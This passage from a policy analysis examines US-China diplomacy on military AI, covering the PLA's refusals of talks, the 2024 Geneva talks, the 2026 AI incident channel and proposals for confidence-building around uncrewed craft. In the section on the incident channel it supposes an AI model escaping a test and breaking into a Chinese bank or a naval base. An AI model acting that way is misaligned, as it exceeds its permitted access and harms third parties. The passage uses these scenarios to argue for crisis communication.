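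Gregory Allen cites autonomous weapons as an example. Chinese diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 and 2018 that China supported a ban on using such weapons, but not on developing them. Meanwhile, Chinese arms companies, including some under military control, were advertising and exporting weapons with lethal autonomous capabilities. Building these weapons doesn't strictly contradict the diplomats' position, but selling them to foreign armies that presumably mean to use them is harder to reconcile with it.

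### Geneva, May 14, 2024

When Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to reopen military communication and, separately, to hold talks on AI, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. Officers resumed their meetings in January 2024, and diplomats and technology officials took up AI that May. Because the talks were separate, neither group was clearly responsible for military AI.

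| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's North American and Oceanian department |
| Also present | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and of industry, the planning commission, the internet regulator, and the office of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
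| Armed forces | None listed | None listed |

The White House (2024) and the Chinese foreign ministry (translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs) listed the same agencies. Neither mentioned a PLA officer, the Chinese defense ministry or the Pentagon. An officer might have attended without being listed, but there is no sign that one did. The Chinese participant closest to military decisions was probably the one from the foreign affairs commission's office, since in Swaine's account that office handles incident reports on their way to Xi.

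Both governments called the discussion constructive. The White House also said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese ministry said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions and pressure, which meant mainly the export controls on advanced chips. Neither announced an agreement. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) notes that both governments had sent mid-level officials and set low expectations.

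Later writers disagree about what went wrong. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also describe a mismatch and say the talks drifted into politics and trade. But the Asia Society thinks both delegations lacked technical expertise. The published lists of agencies slightly support the Asia Society's view, since the American leaders came from the White House and the State Department, but the lists don't show what the other participants knew.

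Washington raised nuclear command at the talks even though the Chinese delegation included nobody from the force that operates China's missiles. Chhabra said in June that the Chinese side had not accepted the American position that autonomous systems should be kept away from nuclear launch decisions, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Chinese delegates wanted to discuss chips, but Chhabra said that American technology controls were not up for negotiation in these talks.

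Xi and Biden did affirm human control over nuclear use that November, but this was an exception made at the leaders' level. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CNAS, says the statement took "a year of grinding diplomacy". In May 2026, CNAS was still urging the two governments to have experts work out what the statement meant in practice and to widen the talks to conventional weapons.

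The more detailed discussion of military AI remained unofficial. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon AI center where Gregory Allen had worked, traveled to Thailand in May 2024, the month of the Geneva talks, for a closed-door Track 2 meeting with Chinese experts. There was still no sign of his successors discussing the subject with the PLA.

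### What Chinese military scholars write

Despite the PLA's refusals, its scholars have written about the risks of military AI. In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed more than 50 Chinese journal articles on AI and future warfare. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or the defense industry, and almost every article that dealt with escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control.

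They describe several ways this could happen. Machines may act faster than commanders can follow, particularly once an army has delegated decisions to the machines. A system whose reasoning nobody can explain may do something unexpected, and the other side may think the action was ordered. Competition may push governments to deploy systems before testing them properly. Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect AI to increase "the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". Others fear that a malfunction could weaken nuclear command and control and lead to an accidental nuclear conflict.

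These arguments are hard to reconcile with the older Chinese theory that Beijing can control a military crisis and even gain from it. A commander who believes that theory can feel safe leaving a phone call unanswered for a while, but he has less reason for confidence if an algorithm might escalate the crisis in the meantime. Bresnick warns, though, that none of these articles is authoritative PLA guidance, and he saw no indication that Beijing would soon change how it handles crises.

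His review also appeared more than two years after the second refusal. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Bresnick works, had found similar fears in 2020, when the Pentagon may have been making its requests. According to CSET, Chinese experts at the time most often argued that AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation, and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. They worried that American AI would overwhelm China's air defenses or leave China less time to respond to an attack. They also tended to overestimate what American systems could do, much as Americans once imagined that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

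A PLA officer who had read this literature would have had good reason to want talks, because AI might cause an accidental war, but also a reason to avoid them, because he thought China was behind.

### Why did the PLA refuse?

The refusals came before the two events often used to explain them. Allen had left the Pentagon by April 2022. China cancelled its military talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August, and Washington imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips in October. Older quarrels over Taiwan and technology may have strained relations, but these two events can't have caused the refusals. They had more effect on later talks. The dispute over Taiwan helped keep the military talks suspended until 2024, and chips took up much of the Chinese side's attention in Geneva.

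The timing supports skepticism about crisis mechanisms as an explanation. Early in 2021, within the period Allen discusses, Zhou used the term "Catch-22" for the two militaries' long argument over whether to make their encounters safer or stop them. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep a safe distance, the Chinese replied, "You are safest when you stay away." An American proposal to discuss accidents involving AI could easily have sounded like another attempt to make encounters safer without stopping them.

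The PLA agreed to join the first meeting of the crisis communications group in October 2020, which is odd if it objected to AI talks because it objected to crisis management. The moral hazard argument also applies poorly to general talks about AI, because exchanging views on how to test software doesn't directly make a surveillance flight near Hainan safer. Zhou described the Catch-22 and supported confidence-building measures on AI in the same article, so one can accept the Chinese complaint about encounters without opposing talks on AI.

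Secrecy is a better explanation, because it gives the PLA a reason to treat AI differently from other subjects. Allen wrote in 2022 that the United States knew very little about how the PLA tests its AI or guards against accidents, and a serious discussion of either would have revealed some of that information. Dahm (2020), in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the PLA believed it was losing the competition in military AI to the United States and Russia. A military that believes it is behind may not want to describe its testing to a country it is trying to catch up with.

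Some Americans have since given that fear a basis. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said that AI talks would help Washington understand China's vulnerabilities, and that refusing to talk would mean giving up the chance to learn "how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was defending dialogue to an American audience, but a PLA officer could quote her as a reason to stay away from the talks.

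Secrecy may not fully explain the refusal, however, because PLA officers could have attended, listened to the Americans describe their own procedures, and said almost nothing. They would have revealed little and might have learned something. Refusing the agenda item makes more sense if the PLA expected awkward questions, or if it didn't want to accept that AI was a proper subject for the two militaries to discuss.

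Allen explains China's refusals by its incentives. The Pentagon already publishes a good deal about its AI safeguards, so China can read about them without offering anything in return. Beijing also gets credit abroad for calling for dialogue, and Allen names an Oxford AI researcher who had praised its diplomacy in a book. These incentives explain why China felt little need to accept talks, but they gave it little reason to refuse. Allen may also be assuming more coordination than there was, since the foreign ministry was earning the praise while the PLA was turning down the requests. He himself says American officials often couldn't tell when one part of the Chinese state wasn't talking to another.

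Allen published the refusals to try to make refusing more damaging to China's reputation. Eighteen months later, Beijing agreed to official AI talks but left the PLA out of its delegation. One would expect this if Allen's explanation were right, because the talks improved China's reputation without requiring the PLA to discuss anything, but one would also expect it if the PLA's motive were secrecy.

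The PLA may have had no special objection to AI. China had been declining strategic dialogue with the United States long before anyone proposed including AI in it. In her 2021 essay for the Stimson Center, Susan Thornton recalled that an Obama-era attempt at talks between the two militaries on strategic stability never got started, and that China dismissed an American invitation to three-way nuclear talks with Russia as "performance art". In 2024 China gave no substantive response to three American proposals for reducing strategic risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*. Contacts of every kind were scarce in the period Allen discusses. Haenle noted in August 2021 that the two governments had only just begun to emerge from more than three years without formal, high-level strategic dialogues.

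This pattern fits Thornton's view that Beijing counts on uncertainty to restrain Washington. If she is right, China's secrecy about AI and its skepticism about hotlines come partly from the same belief. Thornton doesn't treat the reluctance as absolute, since the two governments held talks on cyber warfare under Obama, and she suggested they might try again with new technologies.

Most likely, the PLA refused mainly to protect information about its capabilities, and its distrust of American crisis diplomacy made refusing easier. The seat-belt argument probably mattered less here than it does in disputes over ships and aircraft. A dated record of either request and the Chinese reply could overturn this judgment.

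Some things have changed in the more than four years since the refusals. The Chinese defense ministry has begun to talk about military AI in public, at least to criticize the United States. In March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, warned that unrestricted military use of AI could lead to a world like the one in the *Terminator* films, according to AFP's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026). The two governments have also ended the freeze that followed Geneva. By late September they had held a first meeting of a new AI dialogue, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

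## What did the 2026 agreements set up, and do they reach the Chinese military?

The September 2026 agreements have two tracks. Trade officials negotiated an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, while the two militaries promised each other a memorandum on crisis communication. No PLA body is publicly known to take part in the AI track, and the published accounts of the militaries' November meetings don't mention AI. An accident involving a military AI system could easily end up outside both tracks.

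### How AI ended up with the trade negotiators

Donald Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the two countries would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". China then announced a new AI dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

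According to Geopolitechs, the two governments wanted different things from the 2024 Geneva talks. The Americans treated the talks as a specialized forum for managing risk, while China seemed to see them as another way to steady the relationship, a "cooperation pillar" somewhat like the earlier climate dialogues. The comparison with climate is not reassuring, because Beijing suspended climate cooperation, among other things, over Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan.

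The two governments couldn't simply restart the Geneva talks because, according to the Asia Society, neither the channel nor the State Department post held by one of its American leaders survived the change of administration in Washington. This time the Treasury handled the subject. On September 20, during trade consultations in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident channel to He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of the trade talks. The next day, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two trade teams had discussed AI.

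China's commerce ministry confirmed the arrangement on September 24. Its spokesman called the session the first dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman named He Lifeng and Bessent as the leaders of the two sides, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The session was the first only under the trade mechanism, since diplomats had already met on AI in Geneva.

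The change brings AI to people both presidents listen to. It also links AI more closely to the dispute over advanced chips, which took up much of the Chinese side's attention in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments still need to settle the connection to chip export controls and who should take part in the talks, among other matters. Washington tightened those controls again on November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

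The AI dialogue's link to trade may still protect it. Both governments want to keep their trade truce, which runs only until January 10, 2027, so their trade teams have to keep meeting. Beijing would give up more by walking out of those meetings than it did by cancelling the maritime talks in 2022. But if the trade talks break down, the AI dialogue could break down too.

### One agreement, two descriptions

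Xi was in Washington from September 23 to 25. On the last day, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. Late that night, the White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), on September 26.

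The two governments described the outcome differently. The American column below draws on three news reports of the White House's account: The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
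|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Beijing valued Washington's use of it |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honor its commitment not to develop one |

The governments agree on the channel itself. In the Chinese text's only sentence about it, the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The text doesn't define an incident or name an agency on either side.

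The two governments' accounts also differ on the term "super intelligence". According to the White House, the leaders agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". China's foreign ministry, in a separate statement, only welcomed Washington's use of the term, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US agree on $30 billion tariff reduction and AI dialogue* (2026). Beijing kept "AI" in its own list of outcomes.

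Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people. A channel limited to that would leave out a drone's navigation software and most other systems likely to cause an accident at sea. The White House seems to have meant the term as a new name for AI in general, so the channel probably covers more. Still, an official who didn't want to discuss an incident could use confusion over the term as an excuse, much as Chinese media once accused Lloyd Austin of asking for the wrong general.

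The Chinese text covers AI in item seven and the military memorandum separately, in an unnumbered paragraph after item eight. Under that paragraph, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" and keep searching for the remains of missing American servicemembers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described the military part more loosely, as an agreement to accelerate work on crisis communications.

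The separate paragraph may be only a drafting choice, but it fits the way China is governed. In the numbered items, the parties are the two heads of state or "the two sides", while in the last paragraph they are the two militaries. A commerce or foreign ministry official can't commit the PLA to anything, and the Chinese list avoids implying that one has. The PLA's English news site, China Military, republished the list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) about a minute after Xinhua posted it. That suggests the PLA had no public objection to the AI items, though republishing them is much less than taking part.

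### The military track

In early November 2025, after meeting Dong Jun in Malaysia, Pete Hegseth announced that they had agreed to set up military channels for defusing problems. The policy talks followed in Washington that December, and the maritime talks in Honolulu the next May. The September promise to agree on a memorandum came nearly 11 months after Hegseth's announcement.

Five weeks later, on November 2–3, 2026, the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group met in Washington. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side opposite Senior Colonel Wang Wei. The officials agreed that "practical communication measures" were important, according to Newsroom America, and the Pentagon promised further discussions with the PLA in the coming months. The memorandum doesn't appear in that summary, although the working group, judging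 by its name, was the obvious place to work on it.

On November 13, Chinese defense ministry spokesman Chen Xi said the two sides had discussed how to carry out what the presidents had agreed, strengthen communication, and avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation (Xinhua, *【双语】国防部：中美两国防务部门就各层级交流对话保持沟通协调*, 2026). He didn't mention the memorandum either.

The two militaries may be delaying the signing until a high-level visit. The reporter who questioned Chen had heard that Hegseth and the head of Indo-Pacific Command might soon visit China, which Chen neither confirmed nor denied. The two countries' top officers signed the 2017 joint staff agreement in person in Beijing, and a visit by Hegseth would offer a similar opportunity. The two sides may also still disagree about the text.

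If they do, the old disagreement over what "prevention" means is a likely reason. The two sides could leave it unresolved by using the word in a memorandum without defining it, and both militaries might be content with that until the first incident. Or Beijing may be holding out for language that discourages American operations near China, which would give the Americans a reason not to hurry.

The maritime talks in Shanghai on November 18–20 were more routine. The two militaries reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules of behavior and settled the agenda for their 2027 working group meetings, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). Settling next year's agenda is somewhat useful, given how often these talks have lapsed. Xinhua's account of the Chinese navy's statement includes no complaint about close-in reconnaissance,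 which the navy had raised publicly after the Honolulu session six months earlier. Chinese officers may well have raised it during the talks, since the navy called the discussion "candid".

### How things stood in early December

Neither government appears to have announced that the November exchange on AI took place, and neither military appears to have announced signing the memorandum.

The AI exchange may have happened quietly. China's commerce ministry did not announce the November 13 first meeting of the new US–China Board of Trade until November 19, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But that delay was six days, and by early December the end of the month had passed.

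Trump and Xi did discuss the subject in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterward that they both thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on superintelligence, but that they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The White House could perhaps count this conversation as the exchange it had promised by November, but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting where officials decide who answers hotline calls.

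Trump's position has also shifted. On September 29, three days after the Chinese list came out, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. In Shenzhen he supported minimum guardrails, and the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress the technology. An incident channel is compatible with all these remarks because it doesn't restrict what companies can build. But the American officials negotiating its details can't be very sure how much Trump wants it.

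Most of those details are still missing from the public record.

| | AI incident channel | Military memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads the talks | Bessent and He Lifeng led the first session | Pentagon policy officials; the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation |
| Who would answer | No public information | No public information |
| What would trigger its use | Serious incidents involving a side's own models, in Bessent's description | No public information |
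| Is a reply required? | No public information | No public information |
| Status | No announced start date | No announced signing |

The table's first row is partly inferred. The Chinese list of September 26 doesn't name anyone to run the AI dialogue. But its reference to the "next exchange" suggests a continuation of the New York session, and Treasury Secretary Bessent was still speaking about the talks in mid-November, so the Treasury probably still leads for the United States. Even if Bessent leads the dialogue, he would not staff the channel himself, and neither government has named the office that would.

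Bessent has given the fullest public description of the channel. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he said that when a serious incident involves one country's models, its government should be able to warn the other quickly. EconoTimes points out that public statements don't cover what would happen after a warning.

Suppose a model built by an American company escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank's computers. The company tells the US government, and an American official warns a Chinese one that the intrusion came from a malfunctioning model and was not an attack. The warning is useful even if the Chinese official doesn't reply, because the bank can start looking for the intruder. Using the channel this way only requires somebody on the Chinese side to read the warning, which is less than Austin sought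 in 2023, when he wanted a conversation with a particular minister.

Bessent's description also appears to make warnings optional, since Bessent says only that each government "should be able to" warn the other. The government that knows most about an incident may be the one with the most to hide. If the bank notices the intrusion before any warning arrives, China will want to use the channel to ask about it, and nothing in Bessent's description obliges Washington to answer.

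The Defense Telephone Link looks almost generous by comparison, since its voluntary rules at least include a deadline for replying and an annual review.

### Which channel would carry a military accident?

Bessent's description fits an AI lab's chatbot or coding agent better than a weapon. A government's models could include the software in its drones, but Bessent was speaking as treasury secretary about AI talks with a vice premier, so he was probably thinking mainly of commercial systems. Neither government has said whether military systems are included.

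If an American aircraft under AI control hit a Chinese patrol ship at night, as in the earlier example, American officials would have at least two ways to send a message.

Under the existing procedure, the Pentagon would ask the Office for International Military Cooperation for an urgent call. The request would reach the right institution, which might still decide not to respond.

If they used the AI channel, the message would go to whoever He Lifeng's side had assigned to it. That person might answer quickly and might understand the technical explanation. But he would know nothing about the patrol ship and couldn't tell the PLA to hold its fire. He would have to pass the message to the PLA, which has a separate chain of command.

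The military route therefore seems the natural one for this accident, with the AI channel as a supplement. American officials could use both, but they would need to send identical messages, because conflicting reports helped slow Beijing's response in 2001.

The reverse case, in which a Chinese uncrewed boat veers into an American destroyer, is harder. Any duty to warn would fall on China, but He Lifeng's officials could send the warning only if the PLA had told them about the malfunction. The PLA has twice refused to discuss AI risks with the Pentagon, probably mainly to protect secrets, so it is unlikely to describe a software failure to the trade ministry for relay to the US Treasury.

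A civilian system could also cause a military incident. If a commercial AI agent got into the computers of a Chinese naval base, the United States would regard it as a company's malfunctioning product, but the PLA would have good reason to suspect an American military operation. A warning through the AI channel might then be extremely valuable, but it would have to persuade officers who had no part in setting the channel up.

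A civilian route could still be useful in a military emergency. In 2001, when Joseph Prueher doubted that the foreign ministry was passing on his words, he turned to two people, one of them a banker. He Lifeng runs trade talks that Xi follows closely enough to endorse their results in person. An American message sent through him might reach Xi before the PLA's version does, which would be an improvement on 2001. Using this route could also annoy the PLA, which might then argue for ignoring the message.

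### Has the PLA changed its mind?

There is a reasonable case that the Chinese military has become more open to crisis communication. The two militaries held a working group meeting and a round of maritime talks within three weeks of each other in November. They have an agenda for next year and have promised a new document on the subject Chinese strategists are most skeptical about. Chen said China "values strategic communication with the U.S. military", whereas in 2021 the defense ministry accused Washington of hypocrisy for wanting a hotline at all.

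The PLA has agreed to similar talks with the United States before and later pulled out of some of them. It joined the first meeting of the crisis communications group in October 2020, then boycotted a maritime meeting that December. It agreed to two memoranda in 2014, then cancelled its main military dialogues in 2022. Meetings held while relations are good are therefore little evidence of whether the PLA would answer a call after relations worsen.

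Chinese officials also attribute the recent meetings to the friendship between the two countries' leaders. The navy said the Shanghai session carried out the consensus of the two heads of state, and Chen hoped that better communication would add "positive factors" to the political relationship. In that view, military contact helps build good relations, so Beijing would probably withdraw it when relations sour, which is when an American commander would need it.

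Xi's purges also suggest that any softening by the PLA was most likely his decision. The September promise came about four weeks after China removed Zhang Youxia, and few senior officers remain who could have pushed for a change of doctrine or resisted one. Xi could reverse that decision just as easily.

There is much less evidence of change on military AI. The commerce ministry's accounts of the September session mention neither a PLA body nor the Pentagon. Officers could have attended without an announcement, or could join a later session, but both were also possible with the Geneva talks and nothing resulted.

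Xi, who commands the PLA as chairman of the Central Military Commission, agreed to the AI channel in person, so no Chinese officer can openly reject it. His approval makes PLA participation possible, but someone still has to order an officer to take part. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons also had Xi's authority behind it, yet its practical meaning was still unsettled in May 2026.

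For now, the AI channel bypasses the PLA, which probably made it easier to agree on. The seat-belt argument hardly applies to a warning that a company's model has escaped, because such a warning doesn't make it safer to fly a surveillance plane past Hainan. Beijing could agree without the PLA giving up its objection to crisis mechanisms or disclosing anything about its own systems.

The working group would close the gap most directly by taking up AI, since the PLA already attends it. The group's November agenda included "additional channels", according to Newsroom America. If the Americans proposed one for AI accidents, the request would be roughly the same as the one the PLA turned down twice before 2022, but its commander-in-chief has since endorsed a civilian version.

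## Which AI risk-reduction proposals would meet the same objection?

American researchers were proposing ways to reduce the risks of military AI years before the two governments agreed on an incident channel. As a rough guide, the PLA would apply the seat-belt argument to proposals that make American operations near China safer to conduct, and would resist proposals that expose what Chinese systems can do. Secrecy about those capabilities is probably why it refused to discuss AI at all.

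Other states have reason to worry about exposure too. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that a state has to open itself up to prove it is complying with an arms agreement, but that doing so may reveal weaknesses its rival can exploit. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), the naval analyst Tom Shugart writes that China tends to think verification favors the stronger side. Some Chinese experts believe the United States misused verification to get an opening into Soviet society.

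### The drone China took in 2016

The best precedent for an incident with an uncrewed craft is a minor one from 2016, when the Chinese navy took a US Navy underwater drone. On December 15, the USNS Bowditch, a US survey ship, was recovering two drones about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship that had been following it lowered a boat and took one of them. The drone was a slow, unarmed glider that measured things like the temperature and saltiness of the water. The Pentagon said it was unclassified, and press reports valued it at about $150,000. Its data still had military uses, since temperature and salt affect how sonar works.

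The Bowditch's crew radioed the Chinese ship and asked for the glider back. According to the Pentagon, the Chinese crew acknowledged the message but ignored the request. Washington protested through diplomats and, on December 16, in public. The next day the Chinese defense ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to make sure it didn't endanger shipping, and that China would return it. The ministry also accused the Americans of hyping the matter and told them to stop close-in reconnaissance. On December 20 the Chinese navy handed the glider to an American destroyer, the USS Mustin, near where it had taken it.

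The episode lasted five days, less than half as long as the EP-3 standoff, and the two sides managed it without a call between defense ministers or presidents. That was much easier because there was no crew to bring home. But the glider had not malfunctioned, and the Chinese sailors took it on purpose, so the case doesn't show how Beijing would treat an American drone that hit something by mistake.

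China could object to surveillance by seizing a drone, at far less risk than by flying a fighter across the nose of a crewed plane. Shugart describes uncrewed craft as a possible "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, meaning that a government can act against a machine when acting against people would be too dangerous. An agreement that protected drones would limit that option, and China would lose more than the United States as long as most encounters happen near China's coast.

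### Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021). Their main model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which Washington and Moscow regulated dangerous maneuvers by their warships and agreed to consult regularly. They also drew on prize law, the old rules for capturing ships in wartime, because captains once acted with nearly as little supervision as an autonomous boat does now.

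Their agreement would have set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. It could also have included information about deployments to disputed areas, consultation between the militaries, and a hotline. They suggested that without an agreement, a country could still announce a rule of its own. For example, it could say that its drones would fire only if someone fired at them first, which would prevent drones from starting a fight if every country did the same.

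The proposal would protect military secrets well. Chinese and American captains can see whether each other's drones keep their distance without inspecting the code, so the PLA could follow the rules without explaining its software. Some exposure would remain because, as Shugart points out, a rival can provoke an uncrewed craft to see how it reacts. But that is already possible without an agreement.

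The proposal does badly on the other question, since the rules would mostly protect American drones sent to watch China. Drones already make the moral hazard worse, because a commander with no pilot to lose can send a craft closer. Hu Bo's research group attributed the growth in American reconnaissance flights in 2025 partly to drones. A Chinese strategist could fairly object that the Americans, having already removed the danger to pilots, now want China's help protecting the drones.

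One answer is that a collision without casualties is less likely to lead to war. But this also weakens the case for the agreement, because the rules would have less danger to remove.

The idea has attracted little sustained work. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether such an agreement was feasible. After a workshop on the subject, one participant guessed that people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building for uncrewed systems than in all the time before.

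Shugart proposed a more gradual route in 2024. The United States would first declare its own rules, then negotiate minimal changes through the existing maritime talks, with both sides free to suspend them. More ambitious measures would follow, including shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to navigate. I expect the PLA to resist that promise most, because interfering with a drone's sensors is another fairly safe way to object to surveillance.

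Shugart also wanted a way to signal that a craft was out of control, much as a ship that can't maneuver shows special lights. This would mainly benefit whoever was in the way, including a Chinese crew with an American boat heading straight for them, so the moral hazard argument has less force here. But the signal would be easy to abuse. A drone drifting toward Hainan could broadcast that it was out of control and keep its cameras running. Shugart says outsiders can't readily verify whether a craft is under remote control, and Horowitz and Scharre warned that markings for autonomous craft would work only if both sides had strong reasons to be truthful.

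The incidents agreement is still being proposed. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 article apparently by Horowitz, suggests building it on the current US–China maritime talks. That would save time, but Chinese officers have used those same talks to argue that the way to prevent incidents is for the Americans to leave. The proposal would probably have a better chance if China began to worry about a foreign navy picking up Chinese drones.

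### Notices, off-limits areas and testing

**Notice of tests.** China tested a missile in the Pacific in July 2026, for only the third time, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Before the previous test, in September 2024, it gave the Pentagon some notice. Other countries can detect a long-range missile anyway, so announcing a test reveals little. But if China tested software that steers a group of drones over a closed range in its west, foreign governments might never learn of it without an announcement. The PLA would therefore have a reason, unrelated to moral hazard, to refuse to give notice of AI tests. A narrower rule might avoid this problem by having each side announce only tests in international waters or airspace, where the other side could encounter them by accident.

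**Limits on where autonomous systems operate.** In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre suggested that governments could bar autonomous military systems from some areas, such as airliner routes, areas with overlapping territorial claims, and other countries' exclusive economic zones. The seat-belt argument supports this proposal. Keeping American autonomous craft 200 nautical miles from the Chinese coast would give Beijing part of what it has long asked for. Washington would be the one to object, because it holds that foreign militaries may operate in those waters.

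China would have reservations too. It claims waters that its neighbors also claim and might not want to keep its own drones out of them. Horowitz and Scharre noted that a government could see any such restriction as weakening its claim to the area.

A ban on "autonomous" craft in an exclusion zone would be hard to check, because a navy can see that a drone has entered the zone but can't easily see whether it is flying itself. Shugart proposed exclusion zones for armed uncrewed systems, and an observer can sometimes see whether a drone is armed. Washington would find such a ban easier to accept, but it would leave out the unarmed surveillance drones that Beijing most resents.

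**Exchanges on testing standards** have only a remote connection to patrols, so the main obstacle is secrecy. Horowitz and Scharre thought militaries could describe their testing procedures without revealing technical details, or start with joint civilian research on AI safety. They also saw a drawback for the more open side, because better testing would make its rival's weapons more effective as well as safer. If the PLA is right that it is behind, the Americans have more to teach, so the drawback would be mainly theirs.

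**Limits on AI in nuclear decisions.** Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution take part in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and security. In September 2026, Jiang proposed that neither country let AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, according to Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on such systems. The objection to hotlines would not apply to either rule, because neither would make a US patrol past Hainan safer.

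The PLA could also accept a bare promise without showing anyone its command systems. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's account of the September summit affirmed that AI must stay under human control. Perry World House thinks cooperation may have more potential where AI and nuclear weapons overlap than on other AI or nuclear issues, and in November it began a project to find measures that Beijing might accept. Problems would arise when either side tried to verify the other's promise. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" because each side could otherwise use the phrase for a different degree of autonomy, but even a good definition wouldn't let either side check the other's systems.

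### The cargo ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. CNN revealed the episode on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

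The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into a standard report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials took a closer look and called off the operation. One of CNN's four sources said the report "almost started a war". *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's findings more fully.

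CNN did not specify the ship's destination or its real cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Some accounts are more specific. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the report described nuclear components on their way to Iran, which is a natural guess during a war with Iran.

Huxiu also suggests that the scare led to the AI incident channel, because Bessent proposed the channel two days after the story appeared. But Reuters had reported plans for official AI talks the day before CNN published, and neither government has linked the channel to the scare. The near miss was months old by then, so American officials may have had it in mind, but the dates alone are weak evidence of a connection.

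Suppose the boarding had gone ahead with today's channels in place, and the Americans had found no nuclear components. Beijing would be demanding an explanation while Washington was still working out what had happened, a reversal of their usual roles. The first report to Beijing would probably come from the ship's captain, through its owner or an embassy. Unlike in 2001, Chinese civilian officials would then have their own account of the incident and might be ready to talk sooner.

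Washington would have at least three ways to respond, and they would be useful at different times.

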